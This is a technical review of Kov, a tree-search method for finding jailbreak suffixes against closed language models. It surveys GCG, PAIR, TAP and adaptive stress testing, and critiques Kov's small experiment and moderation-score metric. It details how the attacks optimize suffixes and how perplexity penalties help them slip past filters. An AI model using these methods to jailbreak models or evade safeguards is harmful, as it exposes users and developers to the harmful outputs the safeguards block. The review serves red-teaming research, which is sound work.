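# Kov: searching for jailbreaks of black-box language models with a Markov decision process and tree search

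## Automated jailbreaks and stress testing before Kov

Kov is an algorithm that searches for inputs that make a language model give harmful replies its developer trained it not to give. In *Kov*, Robert J. Moss (2024) modeled this search as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another, and used a planning method called Monte Carlo tree search to find attacks on closed commercial models. This is a form of red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose so that its developers can fix its failures before someone exploits them. Kov draws on research into automated attacks on chatbots, which became effective in 2023, and on adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to look for likely failures in aircraft and vehicle software. These two fields developed largely separately.

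### Tokens, access and transfer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It produces a reply by sampling one token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Companies that release chatbots train them further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which took ingenuity and a lot of time.

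The methods an automated attack can use depend on its access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the model's output probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the replies. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Meta's Llama 2, but OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only as a service, so outsiders had only black-box access to them.

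An attacker can get around this limit by optimizing an input on an open model, called the surrogate model, and then sending it to the closed target model. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was optimized on. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. Researchers have used human readers, keyword rules and other language models to decide which replies count as harmful, so success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

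### GCG: optimizing a suffix on an open model

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that Kov later modified. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix. The suffixes in the paper's main comparison were 20 tokens long. Most of the suffix text reads as nonsense, although some suffixes contain recognizable fragments of an instruction.

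The method needs a number to minimize, and the choice of that number matters a great deal. GCG does not aim at a complete harmful answer, because a request has many possible answers and the attackers wanted one suffix that would serve for many requests. It aims only at the opening of the reply, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates what the user asked for. A model that has begun in this way tends to carry on with the content. Aiming at the first word alone would be too loose, since a suffix could then succeed by changing the subject to something harmless. If $x_{1:n}$ stands for the input tokens, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening, the loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

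$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Minimizing this loss is difficult because text is discrete. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel, and can only replace it with another token. Trying every possible single-token swap would mean testing the whole vocabulary at each position in the suffix, at every step. GCG uses gradients to shortlist swaps instead. For each position, it computes a linear estimate of how much the loss would fall if a given token replaced the current one, and it keeps the 256 tokens with the largest estimated drops. It then draws 512 candidate suffixes at random from these shortlists, each with one token swapped, runs the model on all of them to compute their exact losses, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The standard run repeats this 500 times.

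The gradient estimates are rough, so an exact evaluation follows. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose one position in advance at each step and considered swaps only there. That small difference was important. When the task was to make the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

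To find a suffix that works across many requests and models, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 harmful requests and several open models, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They optimized two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on both of these models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 test requests, including on closed models not used in the optimization.

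| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two suffixes optimized on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes may succeed | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

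The bottom row has the most striking numbers, but it allows up to four attempts at each request, so it doesn't show the success rate of a single suffix. Joining the suffixes into one longer string greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification.

Suffixes tuned on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5. Researchers had already seen such transfer in image recognition, where a picture altered to fool one network often fools another, especially when one network learned from the other's outputs. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this explained part of their success on OpenAI's models and perhaps part of their failure on Claude 2. To test this, they proposed building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes made on those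 would transfer better. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations cannot fully explain the transfer, however, because the suffixes also worked on Google's PaLM 2.

As GCG optimized suffixes on open surrogate models, their transfer to closed models improved for roughly the first half of the run and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates was still slowly falling. The suffixes had begun to overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the surrogates. GCG cannot detect this because its search uses no information from the target model. Kov differs mainly in using the target's replies to guide the search.

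All of these figures describe models from 2023 and are best read as historical results. The tests used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Before publication, Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the published examples to stop working. This report discusses GCG's performance on newer models later.

### PAIR: letting one model rewrite prompts for another

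GCG is a token-level attack. A prompt-level attack instead rewrites the request in ordinary language, much as a human jailbreaker would. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which automates this and needs only black-box access.

PAIR runs as a loop between three models. An attacker model receives a description of the harmful content to obtain and writes a candidate prompt. The target model replies, with no memory of earlier attempts. A judge model then checks whether the reply is a jailbreak, and the loop ends if it is. Otherwise, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. In the main experiments, the attacker was Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. For each request, PAIR ran 30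 of these loops with at most three rounds each, so it queried the target at most 90 times.

The July 2024 revision of the paper reports results for PAIR on 100 harmful requests in ten categories. PAIR succeeded on 51% of them with GPT-3.5, using an average of 33.0 queries per success, and on 48% with GPT-4, using 23.7. Both averages exceed the twenty queries in the paper's title, but with Vicuna PAIR averaged 10.0 queries and succeeded on 88% of requests. It succeeded on 73% with Gemini Pro, but on only 4% with Llama 2, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and none with Claude 2.1. Chao and colleagues attribute the low scores to more extensive safety training of those models.

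These percentages depend heavily on the judge. To choose one, the team had three experts label 100 prompts and replies, then compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, in 88% of cases, but it labelled 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The team preferred Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, which made that error in only 7% of harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The reported success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. They also cannot be compared directly with the 2023 figures for GCG, which are based on different requests, model versions and judging methods.

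Much of PAIR's strength seems to come from making many fresh starts, with the refinement it is named for playing a smaller role. With Vicuna as the target, most successes came on the first or second query of a conversation, and longer conversations added less and less. Past about 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker kept repeating itself. For these reasons, the standard setting uses many short conversations.

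*Tree of Attacks*, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, introduced TAP, which adds branching and pruning to PAIR. The attacker writes several variants of each prompt, an evaluator model discards those that have strayed from the request, and only the prompts with the highest-scoring replies go on to the next round. PAIR is the special case with one branch and no pruning. Branching appears to matter, since TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 84% with it and 48% without it.

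In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG, a token-level attack, needed about 256,000 model evaluations per request (500 steps of 512 candidates), and a typical run occupied a large graphics processor for 1.8 hours. PAIR, a prompt-level attack, took about half a minute and cost under three cents. The comparison somewhat overstates GCG's disadvantage, because its evaluations all run on the attacker's own copy of an open model, where no company can count or block them. Still, GCG needs so many evaluations that it could hardly run directly against a commercial service, even if it did not also need gradients.

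GCG's other weakness is that its suffixes look strange, which software can detect. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token of a text, so natural prose scores low and gibberish scores high. When Chao and colleagues put a perplexity-based filter in front of Vicuna, GCG's success rate dropped from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's dropped only from 88% to 81%. PAIR was less robust on GPT-3.5, where the same filter cut its success rate from 51% to 17%. Both attacks had produced their prompts against undefended models, so neither had adapted to the filter. Even so, the result is a clear reason to want token-level attacks that read more naturally.

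### Adaptive stress testing and Moss's earlier work

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicle software face much the same problem as an attacker of a closed model. They often cannot inspect the system, each trial takes time, and failures are rare. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) gave an influential formulation of this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their method runs the system in a simulator, where a learning algorithm acts as an adversary. The algorithm chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns from each run which ones bring the system closer to failure.

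The mathematical frame is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations that can arise (in stress testing, the condition of the simulated system and its surroundings);
- a set of actions $A$, the choices available, which here are the disturbances;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
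- a reward function $R(s, a)$, a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

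Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, and not just for any failure. The reason is that in many settings some failure is always within reach. An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driver, human or automatic, could avoid the crash. Engineers learn little from such a case. They learn more from a crash that follows from ordinary events. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a reward with three cases, where $x$ is the disturbance, $E$ the set of failure states and $d$ the "miss distance", a measure of how far the run ended from a failure:

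$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure, } s \in E \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

The constant $R_E$ is zero or positive, so a failure receives a higher reward than a near miss. The miss distance lets the search distinguish unsuccessful runs that came close from those that did not. The last line uses a logarithm because adding log-probabilities along a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely chain of events. The discount factor is 1 so that early and late steps count equally in that product.

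Lee and colleagues used a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to solve the MDP. The algorithm grows a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. In each round it follows the branches that look most promising, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, adds a new node, runs the simulation to its end with random choices, and passes the resulting reward back up the path. TAP also builds a tree but permanently deletes weak branches, whereas MCTS keeps them and can return to them if the branches it favoured turn out worse than expected.

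The main application was ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. The testers received prototypes as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they had the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, a list of seeds could represent the hidden state. The search looked for the most likely near mid-air collisions, and the testers passed the results to the ACAS X developers.

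Moss came to language models from this field. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a component of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The component computes the aircraft's path from a whole flight plan. Because running it takes a lot of computation, the search built each plan one waypoint at a time, ran the component once when the plan was complete, and then passed the reward back through the tree. This method found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation or a standard statistical alternative. The paper uses "black-box" for the system under test, which stayed closed, but the simulated environment around it had to expose its probabilities. Kov similarly combines an open surrogate with a closed target.

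The following year, *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) introduced a Julia package for adaptive stress testing of black-box systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) described a simpler way to favour likely failures. This method adds a term for the probability of the disturbance, with a weight chosen by the user, to the quantity that guides the search towards failure. Kov's penalty for unnatural text has much the same form.

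*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month before Kov and also came from Stanford, is the work that most closely connects stress testing with language models. It explicitly treated red teaming as adaptive stress testing. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text from an attacker model, and failure is an unsafe continuation by the model under test. The reward combines a safety classifier's score with the average log-probability of the attacker's text, so an attack receives a higher reward if it resembles something the tested model might have written. Hardy and colleagues argued that such attacks are harder to filter and more likely to come up in everyday use. In their experiments, an attacker trained only to elicit unsafe replies drifted towards less natural text, which supports including naturalness explicitly in the reward.

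The analogy with aircraft has limits. In aviation, the probabilities describe real winds and traffic, so the most likely failure is one that passengers might encounter. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot does not choose words at random, so low log-perplexity is weak evidence of how often anyone will try a given attack. Against a deliberate attacker, measuring naturalness mainly helps test whether filters would catch the input. Unlike Kov, ASTPrompter trains an attacker to steer ordinary conversations, and it attacks models without safety tuning, so there are no refusals to overcome.

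## How Kov searches for a suffix

Moss designed Kov to address three weaknesses of GCG. GCG's suffixes read unnaturally, and it relies on them to transfer directly to the target. It can also get stuck at a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though a better one is a few swaps away.

Kov addresses each weakness with a separate component. Naturalistic GCG (NGCG) adds a penalty for unnatural text to the loss. NGCG-TS runs NGCG inside a tree search, which can look several swaps ahead. An outer tree search sends the resulting suffixes to the target model and uses the replies to choose which ones to revise further. The outer search calls NGCG-TS for each new suffix, and NGCG-TS calls NGCG for each new swap.

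### NGCG: a penalty for unnatural text

NGCG shortlists and tests swaps exactly as GCG does and changes only the quantity to minimize. With $x_{1:n}$ again standing for the input tokens and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the agreeing phrase that should open the reply, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

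The first term is GCG's loss. The expression in brackets is the log-perplexity of the input under the surrogate model. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no preceding text from which to predict it. The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ determines how much the optimizer will let the first term increase to make the input more natural. Setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers GCG, while a very large $\lambda$ would produce a fluent suffix with no effect on the model.

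Although the penalty covers the whole input, only the suffix can change it. If the request takes up the first $m$ tokens, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n-1}\left(C-\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right), \qquad C=-\sum_{i=2}^{m}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The constant $C$ depends only on the request, so it adds the same amount to every suffix's loss and does not change their ranking. The length of the request does matter, because it is part of the divisor. With an eight-token suffix, each suffix token has a weight of $\lambda/19$ after a 12-token request but only $\lambda/39$ after a 32-token one. The same $\lambda$ therefore favours natural suffixes about half as strongly on the longer request.

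The pseudocode for NGCG has $1/(1-n)$ where the equation in the text has $1/(n-1)$. This reverses the sign of the penalty, so a literal implementation of the pseudocode would reward unnatural text. The small error is almost certainly in the pseudocode, because the equation matches Moss's stated aim.

Moss compares NGCG to ARCA, an earlier method for finding inputs and outputs that together show some unwanted behaviour. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) developed ARCA in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They pointed out that the gradient at a token reflects how that token changes the probability of the tokens after it, but not how probable the token itself is given the preceding text. For the last token in a sequence, the gradient of this part of the objective is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly, which takes only one run of the model because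 each run gives the probability of every possible next token.

NGCG, as Moss describes it, has no such correction. It still computes the exact loss of every candidate in its batch, including log-perplexity, so it can select the more natural of two candidates. But it uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, which may exclude those that would read most naturally in context. This probably limits the penalty's effect.

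Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had added a perplexity penalty to GCG almost a year before Moss, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They wanted to test whether an attacker who knew about a perplexity filter could get past it. They gave the penalty a weight $\alpha$ and GCG's loss a weight $1-\alpha$, then measured success on 100 harmful requests. As $\alpha$ rose, the success rate soon fell below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest weight they tried before the attack stopped working, the suffixes almost always passed a filter that averaged over the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that checked ten tokens at a time.

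With the two aims weighted at $\alpha = 0.1$, suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for five. Kov's eight-token suffixes are close to the best of these lengths. Its penalty also seems light. In Moss's plots, the total loss is roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and log-perplexity is around 10 to 15, which implies a $\lambda$ of no more than about 0.1. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.11, so Kov probably operates in the range where the attack still worked, although the two teams may have scaled their losses differently.

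Jain and colleagues concluded that GCG's optimizer could not find a suffix that had low perplexity and also jailbroke the model. They attributed this to the weakness of existing methods for optimizing text, so a stronger search might do better.

### NGCG-TS: looking several swaps ahead

NGCG-TS is an attempt at such a search. It treats the optimization on the surrogate as a Markov decision process, which Moss calls the white-box MDP:

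- A state is the request together with its current suffix.
- An action is a complete new suffix, which the algorithm obtains by running NGCG for one step from the current state.
- The transition puts the new suffix in place of the old one. It involves no chance, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.
- The reward is the negative of the NGCG loss, $-\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$, so a lower loss earns a higher reward.

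Every state in the tree holds a full-length suffix, and each action revises it, whereas Moss and colleagues built their flight plans one waypoint at a time. One NGCG step swaps one token, so a state differs from its parent in at most one place. The tree branches because NGCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs from the same suffix can return different swaps.

GCG keeps only one suffix at a time. In the procedure of Zou and colleagues, it adopts the best candidate in each batch even if that candidate is worse than the current suffix, so it is somewhat less likely to get stuck than the term "local minimum" suggests. But if the choice turns out badly, GCG can't go back to another branch. NGCG-TS keeps the alternatives in its tree and evaluates a swap partly by the suffixes it leads to.

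As an invented example, suppose that one swap lowers the loss to 0.5 and the best next swap leaves it there, while another swap gives a loss of 0.7 but allows a next swap that lowers it to 0.2. GCG would take the first swap. A tree search that adds up the rewards without discounting would choose the second, because the first path totals $-1.0$ and the second $-0.9$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are $-0.75$ and $-0.80$, so the search would choose the first swap, as GCG does. Because the reward counts the loss at every step and not only at the end, NGCG-TS will accept a higher loss at first only if the later gain is large enough and soon enough.

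After looking ahead, NGCG-TS returns whichever first revision has the highest estimated value. The search takes a lot of compute because every new node in the tree requires a full NGCG step with its batch of model evaluations, but it runs entirely on the surrogate, without querying the target.

### The outer search: using the target's replies

NGCG-TS can find a suffix with a low loss on the surrogate, but it cannot tell whether the target will respond to it. Moss therefore defined a second problem, the black-box MDP, whose states and rewards come partly from the target model:

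- A state has two parts, the prompt with its suffix ($s_x$) and the target's reply to that prompt ($s_y$).
- An action is a suffix that NGCG-TS has optimized on the surrogate.
- The transition replaces the old suffix with the new one, sends the prompt to the target and records the reply.
- The reward is the moderation score of that reply, the average of OpenAI's moderation scores over eleven categories of harm, which lies between 0 and 1.

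Moss preferred the average to the highest single score because a search that followed the maximum might switch back and forth between kinds of harm. Averaging tends to make rewards small, since a reply with the top score in one category and zero in the others earns only 1/11, or about 0.09.

Kov solves this MDP with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each round starts at the root of the tree, which is the original prompt. At every node, Kov either requests a new suffix from NGCG-TS or follows one that it already has. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{35}$ suffixes of eight tokens, so a search that always tried a new suffix would never return to a promising branch. Lee and colleagues explain that too few return visits also make the value estimates unreliable.

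The usual solution is progressive widening, which lets the number of branches at a node grow slowly with the number of visits. If $A(s)$ is the set of suffixes tried so far from state $s$, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, Kov adds a suffix only when

$$|A(s)| \leq k_a N(s)^{\alpha_a}$$

where $k_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are settings that the user chooses. With $k_a = 1$ and $\alpha_a = 0.5$, for example, a node would gain new suffixes on visits 1, 2, 4, 9 and 16. On the visits in between, the search has to choose among the suffixes already there.

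To make that choice, Kov uses a rule called UCT, short for upper confidence trees. The rule adds a bonus for exploration to the estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of each suffix $a$. Lee and colleagues, like Moss and colleagues in their flight-planning paper, used the standard form and chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has chosen $a$ from $s$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight given to exploration. A suffix with few visits gets a large bonus because its denominator is small, and a suffix with no visits is tried first. The Kov paper omits the logarithm from the formula in both its main diagram and its pseudocode. This may be a mistake or a deliberate choice, but it changes how a long search behaves.

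Once the search has picked a new suffix, Kov sends the prompt to the target, scores the reply and stores both. If a later round passes through the same suffix, Kov reuses the stored reply. Each round therefore sends the target at most one query, even when its path runs through several older suffixes. But Kov then scores each suffix on only one reply. Commercial chatbots usually sample their replies, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, and the stored score may reflect luck.

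MCTS also needs an estimate of what could follow from a new state. In Kov, random simulations like those of Lee and colleagues would need another NGCG-TS run and another target query for every step. Instead, Kov sends the new prompt to the surrogate and takes the moderation score of the surrogate's reply as the estimated value:

$$V(s') = \text{Score}\left(M_{\text{surrogate}}(s'_x)\right)$$

The estimate and the reward can be combined directly because both are moderation scores between 0 and 1. The surrogate's loss has a different scale and is used only within NGCG-TS.

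The estimate takes little compute, but it depends on the surrogate's response predicting what later revisions will draw from the target, which is a form of the transfer assumption that Moss wanted to avoid. Kov has also just optimized the suffix to make this same surrogate comply, so the surrogate may give harmful replies to most candidates. The estimate would then do little to separate good branches from bad ones. The target's own score only partly corrects for this, because the search adds the two together.

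In the last step, called backup, Kov passes the result up the path it took. The return for each suffix on the path is $q = r + \gamma v'$, where $r$ is the suffix's own moderation score, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v'$ is the value that comes back from the state below. Kov then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $q$ so that it remains the average of all returns so far:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{q - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

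### A round of the search with numbers

The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose that the root has two suffixes and that progressive widening does not yet allow a third. Suffix A has 8 visits and a value of 0.30, and suffix B has 2 visits and a value of 0.20. Take the exploration constant as 0.5 and $N(s)$ as the 10 visits so far. The standard UCT formula gives

$$\text{A: } 0.30 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log 10}{8}} \approx 0.57 \qquad \text{B: } 0.20 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log 10}{2}} \approx 0.74$$

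The search chooses B, although A has the higher value, because B has had so few visits. Without the logarithm, the scores are about 0.86 for A and 1.32 for B, so the search still chooses B. If the values stayed at 0.30 and 0.20, B's share of the visits would keep shrinking under the standard formula, but under the formula in the Kov paper it would stay at about 43% however long the search ran. The difference matters little over a few rounds, but in a long search the Kov formula would waste visits on weak branches.

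Kov has already sent B to the target, and the reply scored 0.10, so it reuses that score and moves down to B's node. There it runs NGCG-TS to get a revised suffix, C, and sends C to the target. Suppose the reply to C scores 0.30, the surrogate's reply to C scores 0.25, and the discount factor is 0.8. The return for C is then $0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.50$, and the return for B is $0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.50$. This is B's third visit, so its value rises to $0.20 + (0.50 - 0.20)/3 = 0.30$, equal to A's.

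If the search stopped here, Kov would return the suffix in the whole tree whose reply from the target scored highest. That is C, provided no reply on A's branch scored above 0.30. Ordinary MCTS would instead return A or B, whichever had the higher value at the root. That works in a game, where a player needs a good next move and can plan again after the opponent's reply, but Kov's user needs one finished suffix. B has a high value mainly because it led to C, and its own reply scored only 0.10. Lee and colleagues similarly had their stress tests record the best path seen, so that the search could not lose it. In Kov, though, picking the highest of many single-reply scores favours suffixes that happened to draw an unusually harmful reply.

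### How Kov differs from GCG and PAIR

The target's reply affects Kov's search only through its moderation score, which influences the branches that Kov visits next. NGCG-TS does not use the reply when it revises a suffix, so it cannot take into account that the target misunderstood the request or gave a harmless answer. The attacker models in PAIR and in TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, do have this information.

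Moss objects that PAIR and TAP depend on hand-written instructions to the attacker model, which are hard to justify and whose separate effects are hard to measure. Kov replaces those instructions with an explicit loss and reward. This makes the method easier to analyse, but someone still has to choose the opening phrase, the penalty weight, the discount factor and the settings of both tree searches by judgement. Kov also has to search again for each request, whereas GCG can optimize one suffix for many requests. Moss left extending Kov to do the same to future work.

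| | GCG | Kov | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of a surrogate model | Weights of a surrogate model, and replies from the target | Replies from the target |
| What the search edits | Single tokens in a suffix | Single tokens in a suffix | The whole prompt |
| Feedback from the target during the search | None | A moderation score for each new suffix | The reply and a judge's verdict on each prompt |
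| Requests covered by one result | One or many | One | One |
| Readability | Mostly nonsense | Still mostly nonsense, despite the penalty | Ordinary language |

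## What the 2024 experiment found and how much it shows

Moss tested Kov on five requests from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built to evaluate GCG. The requests concerned bomb-making, dangerous behaviour on social media, murder, hate crime and racial misinformation. For each one, Kov searched for an eight-token suffix, with Vicuna-7b as the surrogate and GPT-3.5 as the target. Moss then collected ten replies to each finished prompt from four models: GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7b, GPT-4 and FastChat-T5, a small open chatbot. Kov never targeted GPT-4 or FastChat-T5 during the search, so their results measure only how well the suffixes transferred.

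On GPT-3.5, Kov obtained harmful replies to all five requests. GCG obtained them for four, and three of the requests drew harmful replies without any suffix. Every method failed on GPT-4. Moss described the study as preliminary, which is fair.

### Moderation scores and the "aligned" variant

Moss also reported the average moderation score of the replies:

| What the model received | FastChat-T5 | Vicuna-7b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
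|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.002 |
| The request with a GCG suffix | 0.146 | 0.239 | 0.223 | 0.002 |
| The request with a Kov suffix | 0.162 | 0.247 | 0.324 | 0.002 |
| The request with an "aligned" suffix | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Kov's lead over GCG is large only on GPT-3.5. On Vicuna the two are almost equal, even though NGCG-TS reached a lower loss there than GCG did. One would expect this if feedback from the target helps, since GPT-3.5's replies guided the search. But the comparison also favours Kov, because Kov returns the suffix with the highest moderation score on GPT-3.5, the same measure used in the table, while GCG doesn't use those scores.

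The last row comes from a variant of Kov that Moss designed to make replies safer. It keeps the tree search but asks a language model to write suffixes that hold the reply to ethical guidelines. The reward is the negative of the moderation score, so the search favours suffixes that lower harm. On GPT-3.5 the average score dropped from 0.152 to 0.002. Moss reports a significant reduction in all cases, but GPT-4 scored 0.002 with or without the suffix.

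The five aligned suffixes are nearly interchangeable reminders to answer ethically, so one fixed sentence might have worked as well as suffixes found by search. Moss did not test them on prompts that already carried an adversarial suffix, where a defence would have to work. The experiment also did not include harmless requests, which a model might start to refuse after such a reminder.

### What five requests can show

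A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For five successes in five attempts, the lower end is the rate $p$ at which such a run would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.48$$

Kov's success rate on similar requests could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 100%. The same method gives about 28% to 99% for GCG and 15% to 95% for the bare requests. These ranges assume that the five requests are a random sample, but Moss does not explain how they were chosen.

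Kov and GCG differed on only one request, and if the two methods were equally good, Kov would come out ahead on it half the time. Kov's lead over sending the requests unchanged comes from two requests, and Kov would come out ahead on both by chance a quarter of the time.

The bare requests also succeeded surprisingly often. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 complied with only 1.8% of AdvBench requests that had no suffix, against 60% in Moss's test. Moss may have picked unusually easy requests, the newer version may have refused less, or the test of success may have been looser. Moss does not report the moderation score at which a reply counted as a jailbreak, or whether one harmful reply in ten was enough. If it was, a prompt that drew a harmful reply only 10% of the time would have had a 65% chance of counting as a success.

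AdvBench may be part of the problem. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) criticized it as repetitive and sometimes ill-posed, noting that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. They also warned that chatbots may not reliably refuse requests written by language models, as AdvBench's were. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that leading models refused and whose answers a reader can check against known facts.

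The version of GPT-3.5 is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 0125, from January 2024, but the documentation for Moss's code gives it as 0613, from June 2023, as reproduced in *Kov.jl*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which is right, because a company can change what a model refuses between versions. Moss published the code, but no independent reproduction appears to exist.

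### Whether the moderation score measures harm

The moderation score guides Kov's search and is the main measure of its results, so both depend heavily on how well the score tracks harm. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 replies for how far they helped with a harmful request, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared nine automatic evaluators with these ratings, including OpenAI's moderation tool, which they scored by whether it flagged a reply.

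The flag rarely raised a false alarm, averaging 0.019 on replies that people rated as completely harmless. But on replies that people rated as at least partly harmful, its mean error was 0.761, by far the largest of the nine. It was also useless for ranking jailbreak methods. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.103 with the human one, compared with 0.846 and 0.900 for the two evaluators that Souly and colleagues built.

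These figures do not apply exactly to Kov, which uses the tool's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no flag. Scores too low to trigger the flag could still help distinguish between replies during a search. A more serious problem is that the tool scores text for content such as hate, harassment and violence, and a calm set of accurate instructions may contain little of that language. The wording accounts for most of the harm in a reply to the hate-crime request, but the harm in a reply to the bomb-making request depends on whether the information is correct. Kov's reward probably favours violent wording over useful content.

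Souly and colleagues measured usefulness directly. They had a language model judge whether a reply refused the request (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and how specific and convincing it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Kov could use this score as its reward without any other change, because the outer search needs only a number for each reply, but the results might be rather different. Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make a model's answers worse. They tested jailbreaks on a model that had no safety training and so did not refuse, and on harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. One of the GPT-3.5 replies that Moss prints opens with a disclaimer and turns the request into a spy story. Its moderation score does not measure whether the story contains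 any usable information.

The reported scores also seem puzzlingly high. Each score is an average over eleven categories, so Kov's 0.324 on GPT-3.5 would mean that the category scores added up to about 3.6 per reply. A violent and hateful speech might reach that total, but it is hard to see how replies about bomb-making and misinformation could keep the average so high. The chart may show some other summary, such as the highest category score, although it isn't labelled that way.

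### What the ten queries bought

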